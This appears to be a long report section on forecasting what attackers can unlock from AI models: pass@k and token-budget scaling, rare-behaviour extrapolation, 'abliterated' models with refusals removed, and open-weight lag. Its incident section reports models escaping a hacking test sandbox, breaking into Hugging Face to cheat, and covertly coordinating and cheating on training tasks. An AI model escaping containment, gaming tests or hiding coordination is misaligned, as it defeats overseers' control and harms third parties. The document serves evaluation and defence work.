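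*Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, calls for developers to test, before releasing a model's weights, how hard it is to remove its refusals. It objects that developers measure safety in private, against their own standards, and need not publish the results. The gpt-oss study is a partial exception because OpenAI published its results and let outsiders review the method. But OpenAI still chose the tests, set the threshold and decided whether its model had passed.

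## Forecasts of what larger budgets would unlock

OpenAI could afford to simulate a well-funded attacker in its gpt-oss study, but most evaluators have less to spend than the attackers they worry about. They also have to test a model on many tasks, while an attacker may need to succeed at only one. Evaluators can instead measure a model at several small budgets, fit a curve to the scores and extend it to estimate reachable capability (the best score within a budget) at a budget they can't afford.

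### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to spend more on a task is to try it again. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 2%, ten attempts succeed at least once about 18% of the time, and 100 attempts about 87% of the time.

The formula works for a single task, but it overestimates the benefit of repeated attempts when an evaluator applies it to the average success rate across tasks that differ in difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds 3.9% of the time on half the tasks and 0.1% of the time on the other half. The average is 2%, and the formula would predict that 100 attempts solve 87% of the tasks. In fact, 100 attempts would solve about 98% of the easier tasks and 10% of the harder ones, or 54% overall. Reaching 87% would take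 more than 1,300 attempts, because many of the extra attempts go to tasks that the model has already solved.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They used records of small models attempting 128 mathematics problems and of leading models responding to 159 harmful prompts. On each problem or prompt, the failure rate fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over all of them usually improved much more slowly, roughly according to

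−log(average pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. A small number of tasks with tiny success rates cause the slowdown. One small Llama model was an exception. Every harmful prompt got through to it within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no very hard cases to slow the average down. A forecast for a large k therefore depends mostly on the tasks that a model almost never solves, and a small sample says very little about those.

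The usual way to forecast pass@k is to fit a straight line to this relation on logarithmic axes. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found that this often gives very inaccurate forecasts, sometimes predicting success rates above 100%. One problem is that the estimates for different values of k all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent.

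Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how success rates vary between tasks. They give each new attempt to whichever task has the fewest successes so far, then fit a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) to the counts of successes and failures. Averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over that distribution gives the forecast. They tested this on records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in coding, mathematics and harmful requests. Using a small share of the data, they forecast success at up to 1,000 attempts more accurately than the two older methods did across models and datasets.

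Their method still assumes that the model has some chance of solving every task, because a beta distribution cannot represent a share of tasks that are impossible. With enough attempts, the forecast always approaches 100%. The method also assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not cover an agent that learns from its mistakes or an attacker who changes the prompt after each failure.

### What 367 attempts would mean for an attacker

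Wallace and colleagues made a forecast of this kind for the professional hacking challenges in the gpt-oss study. They fitted

pass@k = 100·(1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

where α allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. If α were 0.5, for example, 100 attempts would be worth only 10 independent ones. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75%.

This figure is rough. Wallace and colleagues publish neither the fitted values of p and α nor an error range, and they give the target as 75% in the text but 50% in a chart caption. The curve also approaches 100% by construction, whereas if more than a quarter of the challenges were beyond the model, no number of attempts would get it to 75%. The estimate supports little more than the conclusion that reaching the target would take hundreds of attempts, if it can be done at all.

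Needing hundreds of attempts is less of an obstacle when the attacker can work in private. Someone searching open-source software for flaws can test a private copy, where failed attempts use up only computing time. Wallace and colleagues think this many attempts may be feasible for a well-resourced group working this way, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay unseen on a live system. If each attempt on a bank's live system had a 1% chance of alerting the defenders, an attacker who needed all 367 would have only a 2.5% chance of going unnoticed.

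The attacker must also be able to recognise success. This is easy in a hacking challenge, because an attempt either finds the hidden text or doesn't. With a plan for laboratory work, somebody would have to judge which of 367 answers was right.

### Longer attempts

An attacker can also let the model work longer on each attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reported that success on its hacking tasks rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. Around 8% of the tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released from November 2025 onwards gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did.

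AISI found the same pattern in The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network attack that it also used to test Kimi K3. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported results with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Anthropic's Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. AISI later added that no model had finished the exercise with less than 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks. The exercise did not penalize models for setting off alarms.

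*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a broader AISI study, also covers other kinds of work. It gave models much larger budgets than published tests normally allow. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and a program summarised earlier work when it grew too long for the model to take in. The gains in the table are averages over six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The two cyber tests used partly different models, and the study gives no comparable gain for those tests.

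| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tried | Average gain (points) | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | – | 50 million | – | All 10 |
| The Last Ones | – | 100 million | – | 3 of 5 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Some |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Some |
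| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
| HealthBench (health questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |

The gains on the two software tests were small partly because their usual budgets are already generous. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied between models by almost as much as the average gain on each test.

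If success rises by the same amount with each doubling of the token budget, forecasting success at larger budgets is simple. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 percentage points per doubling, so if the rate held, the model would succeed about 53% of the time with 1 billion tokens.

This forecast may well be too high. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rated their solutions with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. Spending ten times as many tokens on independent attempts and keeping the best adds exactly 400 points. Every agent kept improving as its budget grew, but at the largest budgets all four gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase on the pooled results. Past some point, then,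 an attacker would do better to start a new attempt than to let the agent continue.

The slope can also change between versions of one model. In April, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further gains beyond that. McFadyen and colleagues tested a newer version, which completed more of the attack but levelled off within the same budget.

Results also depend on how the attacker divides the tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, models averaged 42% with one long attempt, but 61% when ten shorter attempts shared the same budget and the best one counted. On HealthBench, where longer attempts had added almost nothing, dividing the budget raised the average from 0.50 to 0.78, so the apparent limit there came partly from how the models used their tokens. But ten attempts help only an attacker who can pick out the best one. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models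 did slightly worse with the budget divided.

Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. If one in five succeeded, the cost per success would be $50. The cost per success falls at first as the budget grows, because more attempts succeed, and then rises as hopeless attempts use more tokens. Its lowest point is a practical estimate of the unlocking cost for a single task, at least for an attacker who can tolerate failed attempts.

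### Predicting an ability before it appears

All these forecasts start from a model that sometimes succeeds. If every existing model scores no better than chance, there is no trend to extrapolate. In 2024, Snell, Wallace and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. On some tests, models score at chance level until they are good enough at predicting text, and then their scores start to rise. Fine-tuning on the test's subject makes scores start to rise in weaker models, and with more fine-tuning data this happens in even weaker ones. Snell and colleagues extrapolated from this pattern to predict when scores would start to rise without fine-tuning.

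They first collected versions of a small model saved at different stages of pre-training. They described each version by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, so lower is better. They then fine-tuned each version on different amounts of data and recorded its accuracy. If L is the loss and D the number of fine-tuning examples, they fitted

accuracy = A·max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k·log(D)^α + C

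Accuracy stays at a floor, B, until the loss falls below a threshold, E(D), and then rises in a straight line with slope A. The constants k, α and C describe how the threshold moves as the amount of fine-tuning data, D, grows. Setting D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives the predicted threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to models with 3 billion weights and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted starting point was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true one. They could predict successfully on general knowledge and mathematical word problems using models trained with about a quarter of the necessary compute, but needed about half for common-sense questions and grammar.

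An error of 0.1 nats in predicted loss can correspond to a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for a hard programming test on which every Llama 2 model scored close to zero. They predicted that the ability would appear at a loss 0.15 nats lower than that of the largest model, which had 70 billion weights. Reaching that loss would take a model with about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this prediction.

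The method treats pre-training loss as a good summary of what a model can do, but this assumption has become less reliable because many of the gains since 2024 came from training after pre-training. For example, Nous Research trained Llama 3.1 405B to reason at length a year after Meta had finished the original, which greatly improved the model's mathematics. Forecasters could not have predicted this improvement from the original model's loss. The method also doesn't show whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or speeds up its formation, a question Snell and colleagues left open.

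### Predicting rare behaviour from a small sample

The developer of a closed model may test a few thousand prompts before release and then receive billions from users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how bad the worst of a large number of prompts will be.

They start by measuring, for each test prompt, the probability p that the model gives a harmful response. This can be far below 1%, so a single refusal reveals little. They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest. If one prompt in n scores at least ψ, extreme value theory (the statistics of maximums) suggests that for high scores

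log(1/n) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten points and extend the line to a larger n. The predicted score for the worst of n prompts is ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability. (The paper has a sign wrong in its last step.)

For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 gets a harmful response with probability 10^(−4), and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10^(−3). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to 2.25 and then to 1.69. The worst prompt in 100,000 would therefore get a harmful response about 2% of the time, although no prompt in the test did so more than 0.1% of the time.

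Jones and colleagues tested the method with prompts asking about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions, which had only been pre-trained. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. Overestimating is the better error for a safety test, and the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

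Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but only a rough proxy for useful help. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. That may be reasonable for ordinary use, but an attacker who studies each refusal and rewrites the prompt is not drawing prompts at random. The method also does not cover an attacker who changes the model's weights. It forecasts how often the safeguards will fail, not what the model could do without them.

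Researchers have since looked for more efficient ways to find examples of rare behaviour. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared several and found that no earlier training method did better than a simple baseline, which is to sample the model until the behaviour turns up and then fine-tune a copy on those examples. The baseline fails if the behaviour is too rare to turn up in the samples, because there are no examples to fine-tune on.

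### When extrapolation fails

More resources sometimes make results worse. *TML-Bench* (2026) gave agents 4, 10 and 20 minutes to work on data-science problems. In 17 of the 40 combinations of model and problem, results got worse at least once as the time increased. Some of the drops were probably luck, since each setting had only five runs, but an evaluator who fitted a smooth curve to one model's results could easily get the slope wrong.

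The test itself can also cause a plateau. McFadyen and colleagues ended an attempt when the model kept submitting equivalent answers, and on four of their five main tests at least 92% of the attempts without feedback ended this way. A person watching the model could have suggested another approach.

Sudden jumps are a worse problem for safety because they make forecasts too low. AISI finds that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with how long the task would take a person, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's. With a budget of 50 million tokens, a model might score zero on every week-long task, and extrapolating from those scores would predict zero at any budget. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a test of computer science research, has 48 tasks, 16 of which none of the 12 agents solved. An evaluator can't tell from the scores which of those 16 tasks an agent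 would solve with a larger budget. The leading agent also changes with the amount spent per run, so an evaluator who picks the best model at a low budget may be forecasting for a model that won't lead at a higher one.

A new technique can shift the whole curve of performance against spending. Agents that work for a long time have to shorten their record of earlier steps, and *CliffCompaction* (2026) introduced a cheaper way to do this. The new method cut the cost of three runs of the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on every TerminalBench task from $91.65 to $58.01, which is less than the cost of one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. With it, the three runs matched the score of the strongest closed model in the comparison. Any earlier forecast in dollars for Kimi K2.6 would have become out of date, even though the model's weights had not changed.

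Contaminated tests can distort a forecast in both directions. If a model has memorised the answers to half the tasks, it solves them almost immediately at any budget. Its score therefore overstates how well it would do on new tasks, but the curve of score against budget looks too flat because fewer tasks are left for extra computing time to solve. McFadyen and colleagues warn that newer models may have seen some of the public FrontierMath problems in training. They used only 12 of these problems, so each one is worth more than eight percentage points.

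### Reporting a range

McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores across a range of budgets, along with the conditions of the test. They also provide a simple measure of whether a score is still rising at the largest budget tried:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log10(2)

y(cap) is the score at that budget, and y(cap/2) is the score at half of it. The result is the number of points the model would gain from a tenfold increase in budget if the slope stayed the same. A result below one point counts as a plateau.

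Suppose a model scores 50% with 25 million tokens and 53% with 50 million. Then g, the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, is about 10 percentage points. With 500 million tokens, the score would be 63% if that gain continues and 53% if the curve levels off immediately. An evaluator could report "53% measured at 50 million tokens; 53% to 63% forecast at 500 million, with the present scaffold and ten attempts per task". If the danger threshold were 60%, this range would show that the model might reach it, whereas a single estimate of 58% would suggest that it wouldn't.

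Even this range covers only uncertainty about the slope. The evaluator should widen it to allow for luck by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts and refitting the curve. The evaluator can also fit the curve without the results from the largest budgets and check how well it predicts them. If a curve fitted to budgets of up to 10 million tokens misses the real score at 50 million by six points, a forecast for 500 million needs a margin of at least six points. No statistical margin covers a new technique or a sudden jump, so the forecast should also state its date and the methods it assumes.

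When the threshold falls inside the range, a larger test may be cheaper than it sounds. If AISI's average cost of $10 per attempt rose in proportion to the budget, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking challenges with 500 million tokens would cost about $35,500. AISI keeps a much lower limit of 2.5 million tokens for tracking progress over time. It explained in May 2026 that without this limit, the latest models succeed too often for it to calculate the length of task they can handle. In July it was still developing ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, and to find the smallest budget at which a model stops solving harder tasks.

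## Evidence from released models and from people who use them

After a model is released, other people modify it, build competing models and use it. What they achieve is a check on the estimates evaluators made before release, but an uneven one, because much of what happens to a model after release leaves no public record.

### Versions without refusals

In OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning study, the team first had to stop the model from refusing. Real attackers can usually skip this step, because hobbyists have already done it and posted the results on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. A common label is "abliterated", which means the model has been edited so that it no longer refuses. In November 2026, *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) reported over 9,000 models with that word in their names. Some have millions of downloads.

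These counts are rough. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 for July, based on three labels instead of one. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used a program trained to recognise uncensored models by their links to other models and datasets instead of by labels. It found over 11,000 as early as August 2025, so a search by name probably misses many. But several uploads may be copies of one model in different formats, and a count doesn't show how capable the models are.

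Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and by 11 November Stokel-Walker had found an "unrestricted" version on Hugging Face. If the label is accurate, someone needed at most a week to remove the refusals. Hugging Face takes down some altered models. In October it removed a version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, that the uploader had openly marketed for hacking, but another altered version from the same uploader was still there a month later.

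Evaluators therefore have good reason to assume that an open-weight model will lose its refusals. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point, reported that abliterated models had almost no guardrails in a pilot test of how models respond to terrorism-related requests. Sometimes the model doesn't need to be altered. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was set.

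### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Outsiders can't remove the safeguards from a closed model in this way, because they don't have the weights. But they can wait until somebody publishes an equally capable open-weight model, and several groups have measured how long that takes.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match closed ones on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best closed model then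 scored 368.

Raschka's figures don't show a steady trend. The lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. It was 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December 2026 and was the best American open-weight model.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on an index of hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can exploit a software flaw. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out after the comparison.

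In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a slightly shorter lag of four to seven months, based on comparing GLM-5.2 with closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. The lag had been six to ten months for models released in most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that the gap had "broadly held". On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June.

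Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found the reverse for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. Its general ability was similar to that of a closed model from December 2025, and its hacking ability to that of a closed model from February 2026.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
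|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release; 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI | General | Average for the best models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks; just under 7 on a simulated network |
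| Lee and Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, counting from June to the release of the weights |

The estimated lag depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that models have seen some of the public questions in training. If so, the shorter estimates in the table may understate the lag. AISI's may overstate it, because AISI made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' best performance.

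### Why the lag matters, and why it is not a breakout time

Suppose a developer builds a dangerous closed model and protects it with safeguards that nobody can get past. If an equally capable open-weight model comes out six months later, attackers will use that one instead. Even these safeguards therefore delay attackers by only six months. They still matter for the developer's next model, but again only until an open-weight model matches it.

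AISI calls this preparation time for defenders. Anthropic tried to use it in April 2026, when it gave its strongest hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations so they could repair their software first. The organisations found more than 10,000 flaws. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. By late September, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reported that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

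Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had an interest in making its own caution look justified. But Epoch AI's tests support the main point. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users.

The preparation time also depends on the attacker. An attacker who can rent a server has to wait only for the weights to be released, while one with a home computer needs a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 estimate that models of that size catch up with the frontier within a year. The price of computing matters less. AISI estimated that a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with a weaker open-weight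 model from DeepSeek.

These lags measure how long rival companies take to build and publish another model, often at great expense, whereas breakout time measures how long it takes to unlock a model that already exists. If every company stopped publishing weights tomorrow, the lags would grow by a day each day, while the breakout times of models already published would stay the same or fall. The lags also start from a closed model's public release, but Raschka notes that the developer may have reached the same score earlier with a private model.

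Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2. In an announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that it had started from the pre-trained model behind GLM-5.2 and that the whole improvement came from later training. If that later training cost far less than training a new model, then any hacking ability GLM-5.3 gained was a latent capability of GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public.

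Two months isn't a proper measurement of the breakout time, because Z.ai may have started work before June, and an outsider without its training system would probably have needed longer. Still, it is a reason for caution about tests of the released version. AISI wrote in July that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do. That may be right for gains from better prompts and scaffolds, but it was too low an estimate of what a skilled developer could add by the end of the summer.

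### The 2026 incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The models used a previously unknown software flaw and took information that helped them cheat on the test, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an August 2026 paper by Carter Musheno for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The paper adds that other companies' models have since escaped from hacking tests too.

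Earlier tests had given some indication that models could do this. In April, AISI saw Mythos Preview take over a whole simulated network in some of its attempts. But nobody was defending that network, and as the journalist Tom Quinn reported, AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The incident partly answered this question, though for a different company's models, which got into a real company's working systems without human direction.

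Before the incident, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May that some security professionals doubted that access to such a model would immediately let criminals do anything new. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), also from May, described early users who still had to direct the models and check their work. Both groups were mostly discussing how much a model helps a human attacker, so the incident doesn't prove them wrong. It does suggest that the need for human direction limited the models less than it seemed to.

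The more serious mistake was in the design of the test. An isolated environment is safe only if the model can't break out of it. Evaluators who rely on one therefore assume an upper limit on the ability they are trying to measure, and if they are wrong, they find out when the model escapes.

The training records were better evidence than test scores, and someone reading them might have predicted the break-in. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, models in training at OpenAI had accidentally been given impossible tasks some weeks earlier, and had used shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat. OpenAI noticed only after this caused an outage. It fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the break-in. Even a perfect measurement of hacking ability would not have predicted the break-in, because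 it would have shown only that the models were able to attack another company.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

In a June review, Epoch AI examined whether Mythos Preview was the leap that Anthropic had claimed. It distinguished between finding a flaw in software and building an exploit, which is a working way to take advantage of the flaw.

The claim held up for exploits. On Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which sceptics had called just as good, was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Part of the disagreement arose because some published scores were for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. Both models also scored so close to the maximum on several benchmarks that those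 benchmarks could hardly separate them.

An evaluator who tests an unfinished version of a model before release, using a test that is nearly too easy, can underestimate the model people end up using even if every measurement is correct.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. No benchmark of this skill was hard enough, so Epoch AI looked at how many flaws 21 organisations were recording. The number of serious ones was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the partners were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money, and someone would have to run one with the new budget to find out.

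The maintainers of curl, a widely used piece of software that other AI tools had already checked, received five findings from Mythos Preview, of which one was a minor flaw and four were false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws. It could also mean that curl had few flaws left to find. The review concludes that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious, both of which save human work.

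### From a written protocol to the laboratory

In biology, researchers have tested people using models as well as the models themselves, which gives a better idea of how a model's score relates to actual harm. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts used either a frontier model or the internet alone to write a virology laboratory protocol. Those with the model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one.

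Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, the result would imply about 34% in the group with the model. If 40% had, it would imply about 76%. Either way the effect is large, but participants only had to write the protocol, not carry it out.

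In another trial, 153 people worked on a task with several stages in a real laboratory, either with or without the leading AI models of mid-2025. The trial found that AI had no significant effect on how many people completed the task.

How reassuring this is depends on how many people would have finished without help. Suppose the trial had two equal groups and 5% of the unaided group finished, a low rate assumed because such work is hard for beginners. If AI multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.7, as it did for writing, about 20% of the other group would finish, and a trial of this size would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If AI only doubled the completion rate to 10%, that chance would fall to about 20%. So the result is fairly good evidence that the help people got with writing did not fully carry over to lab work, but poor evidence that the models gave no help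 at all.

The two findings are compatible. A protocol leaves out materials, manual technique and repeated checking, much as nuclear breakout time leaves out weaponization. A developer that treats a high score on written questions as proof that someone could build a weapon will overestimate the danger from a novice.

One objection is that trials like this date quickly. The models tested were about a year and a half old by December 2026, and if downloadable models take three or four months to catch up, people could probably download something as good by the end of 2025. Some relevant skills have also improved a great deal. On an Epoch AI test in which models look at photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and reason about the assembly, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. A model that can tell from a photograph what has gone wrong could be more useful to a beginner in a laboratory,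 although furniture is a much easier case.

I don't think this reply justifies ignoring the trial, though it does limit what anyone can conclude from it about current models.

A more capable model might help the participants a lot if they failed because they couldn't work out what had gone wrong, but it would help little if their hands were clumsy or their samples were contaminated. Repeating a laboratory trial for every new model would be too slow. Researchers could instead rerun the written test for each model and repeat the laboratory trial occasionally, to learn how much of an improvement on the test carries over to laboratory work.

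AI can help expert laboratories that already have everything else they need. CSIS describes work published in August 2026 in which researchers used specialised AI models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. This took skilled staff, purpose-trained models, DNA synthesis and a great deal of screening, so it is only weak evidence of what novices could do with AI.

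### Measuring the distance to harm

CSIS proposes building these differences into the tests. In its paper, an actor's resources are a ladder, and a gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible. A state, a criminal group and a lone novice start with different parts of the ladder already built, and AI adds some of the missing rungs. Evaluators would measure how much closer the model brings each actor to the gate.

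For each case, CSIS wants a record of the harmful outcome, what the actor already has, and which bottleneck the model weakens. The record would also cover how much the model changes the speed, scale, reliability, secrecy or expertise involved, what human work and physical obstacles remain, and whether the same ability also helps defenders. CAISI would coordinate the tests with other government departments and national laboratories. The tests would compare novices, experts, organisations and states with and without the model.

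This includes the work after a model reaches a dangerous score, which an AI breakout time leaves out. Suppose an attacker needs six weeks to bring a model to that score and then two years of laboratory work. Cutting the six weeks to a day would barely change the total. For an attack on a computer network, the later work might take only days, so the same cut would remove most of the delay. A single threshold score can't reflect this difference.

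The proposal is still an outline, with no unit of distance and no worked measurement. A ladder makes it tempting to count rungs, which was the mistake in the old indices of nuclear latency. Seriously asking which bottleneck the model weakens should prevent this. Evaluators also can't recruit a hostile state for a trial, so for the most capable actors they would still need a bounding adversary of the kind Clymer describes.

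### Private use and unreported failures

When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, nobody else can see what they do with it. AISI describes such systems as "beyond monitoring". *Consiglieres in the Shadow* notes that criminals run uncensored models behind the malicious services they offer, so even a victim who knows about the service may not know which model it used.

A lack of known cases is weak evidence. If investigators could trace one in twenty attacks to the model that helped with it, there would be about an even chance that they would trace none of 14 attacks. People who try to misuse a model and fail rarely report it, so nobody can calculate a success rate. CTC Sentinel points out that when safeguards stop someone, nobody learns how much the model would have helped.

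Public evidence can be ambiguous too. At the end of October 2026, after a wave of critical software flaws that some people called "Black October", the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reconsidered the danger from open models in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). But every disclosed flaw is one that somebody found and reported, and Lambert thought the heavy load on security teams "seems like the system working". Disclosures would rise whether AI was helping defenders or attackers more.

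## Safety margins in developers' frameworks and in law

Developers must decide whether to release a model before anyone can observe what attackers will do with it. Their tests may have missed something, so they can add a safety margin to the measured score to allow for what later elicitation might unlock. The largest developers describe how they make these decisions in published safety frameworks, which are mostly voluntary. European Union law also requires them to assess the risks.

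### How a margin changes a verdict

Suppose a model scores 50 on a test of a dangerous skill, and the developer requires stronger safeguards at 60. If the developer adds a safety margin of 5 points, it treats the score as 55 and releases the model as it is. A margin of 15 would bring the adjusted score to 65, and the developer would have to add the safeguards before release.

Expressing a margin as an attacker's effort makes it easier to judge. If the model gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in tokens, a margin of 5 points covers an attacker who uses about three times as many tokens as the evaluators did, and a margin of 15 points covers one who uses about 32 times as many. Both estimates assume that the attacker gains nothing from new techniques.

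Past gains can also guide the size of the margin. METR's work on GPT-4 agents added about 8 points, though this could have been chance. A margin of 15 points would have covered that gain, but a margin of 5 would not. Neither would have covered the much larger gains from OpenAI's fine-tuning of GPT-4 or from removing gpt-oss-120b's refusals. Developers therefore need to remove refusals and fine-tune the model before they test it, and use the margin only for what they might still have missed.

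### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set a sixfold safety margin: a model that passed the tests was supposed to need at least six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, so a model trained with twice the computing power and algorithms that are twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. The company would test its models again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months to catch improvements made after pre-training.

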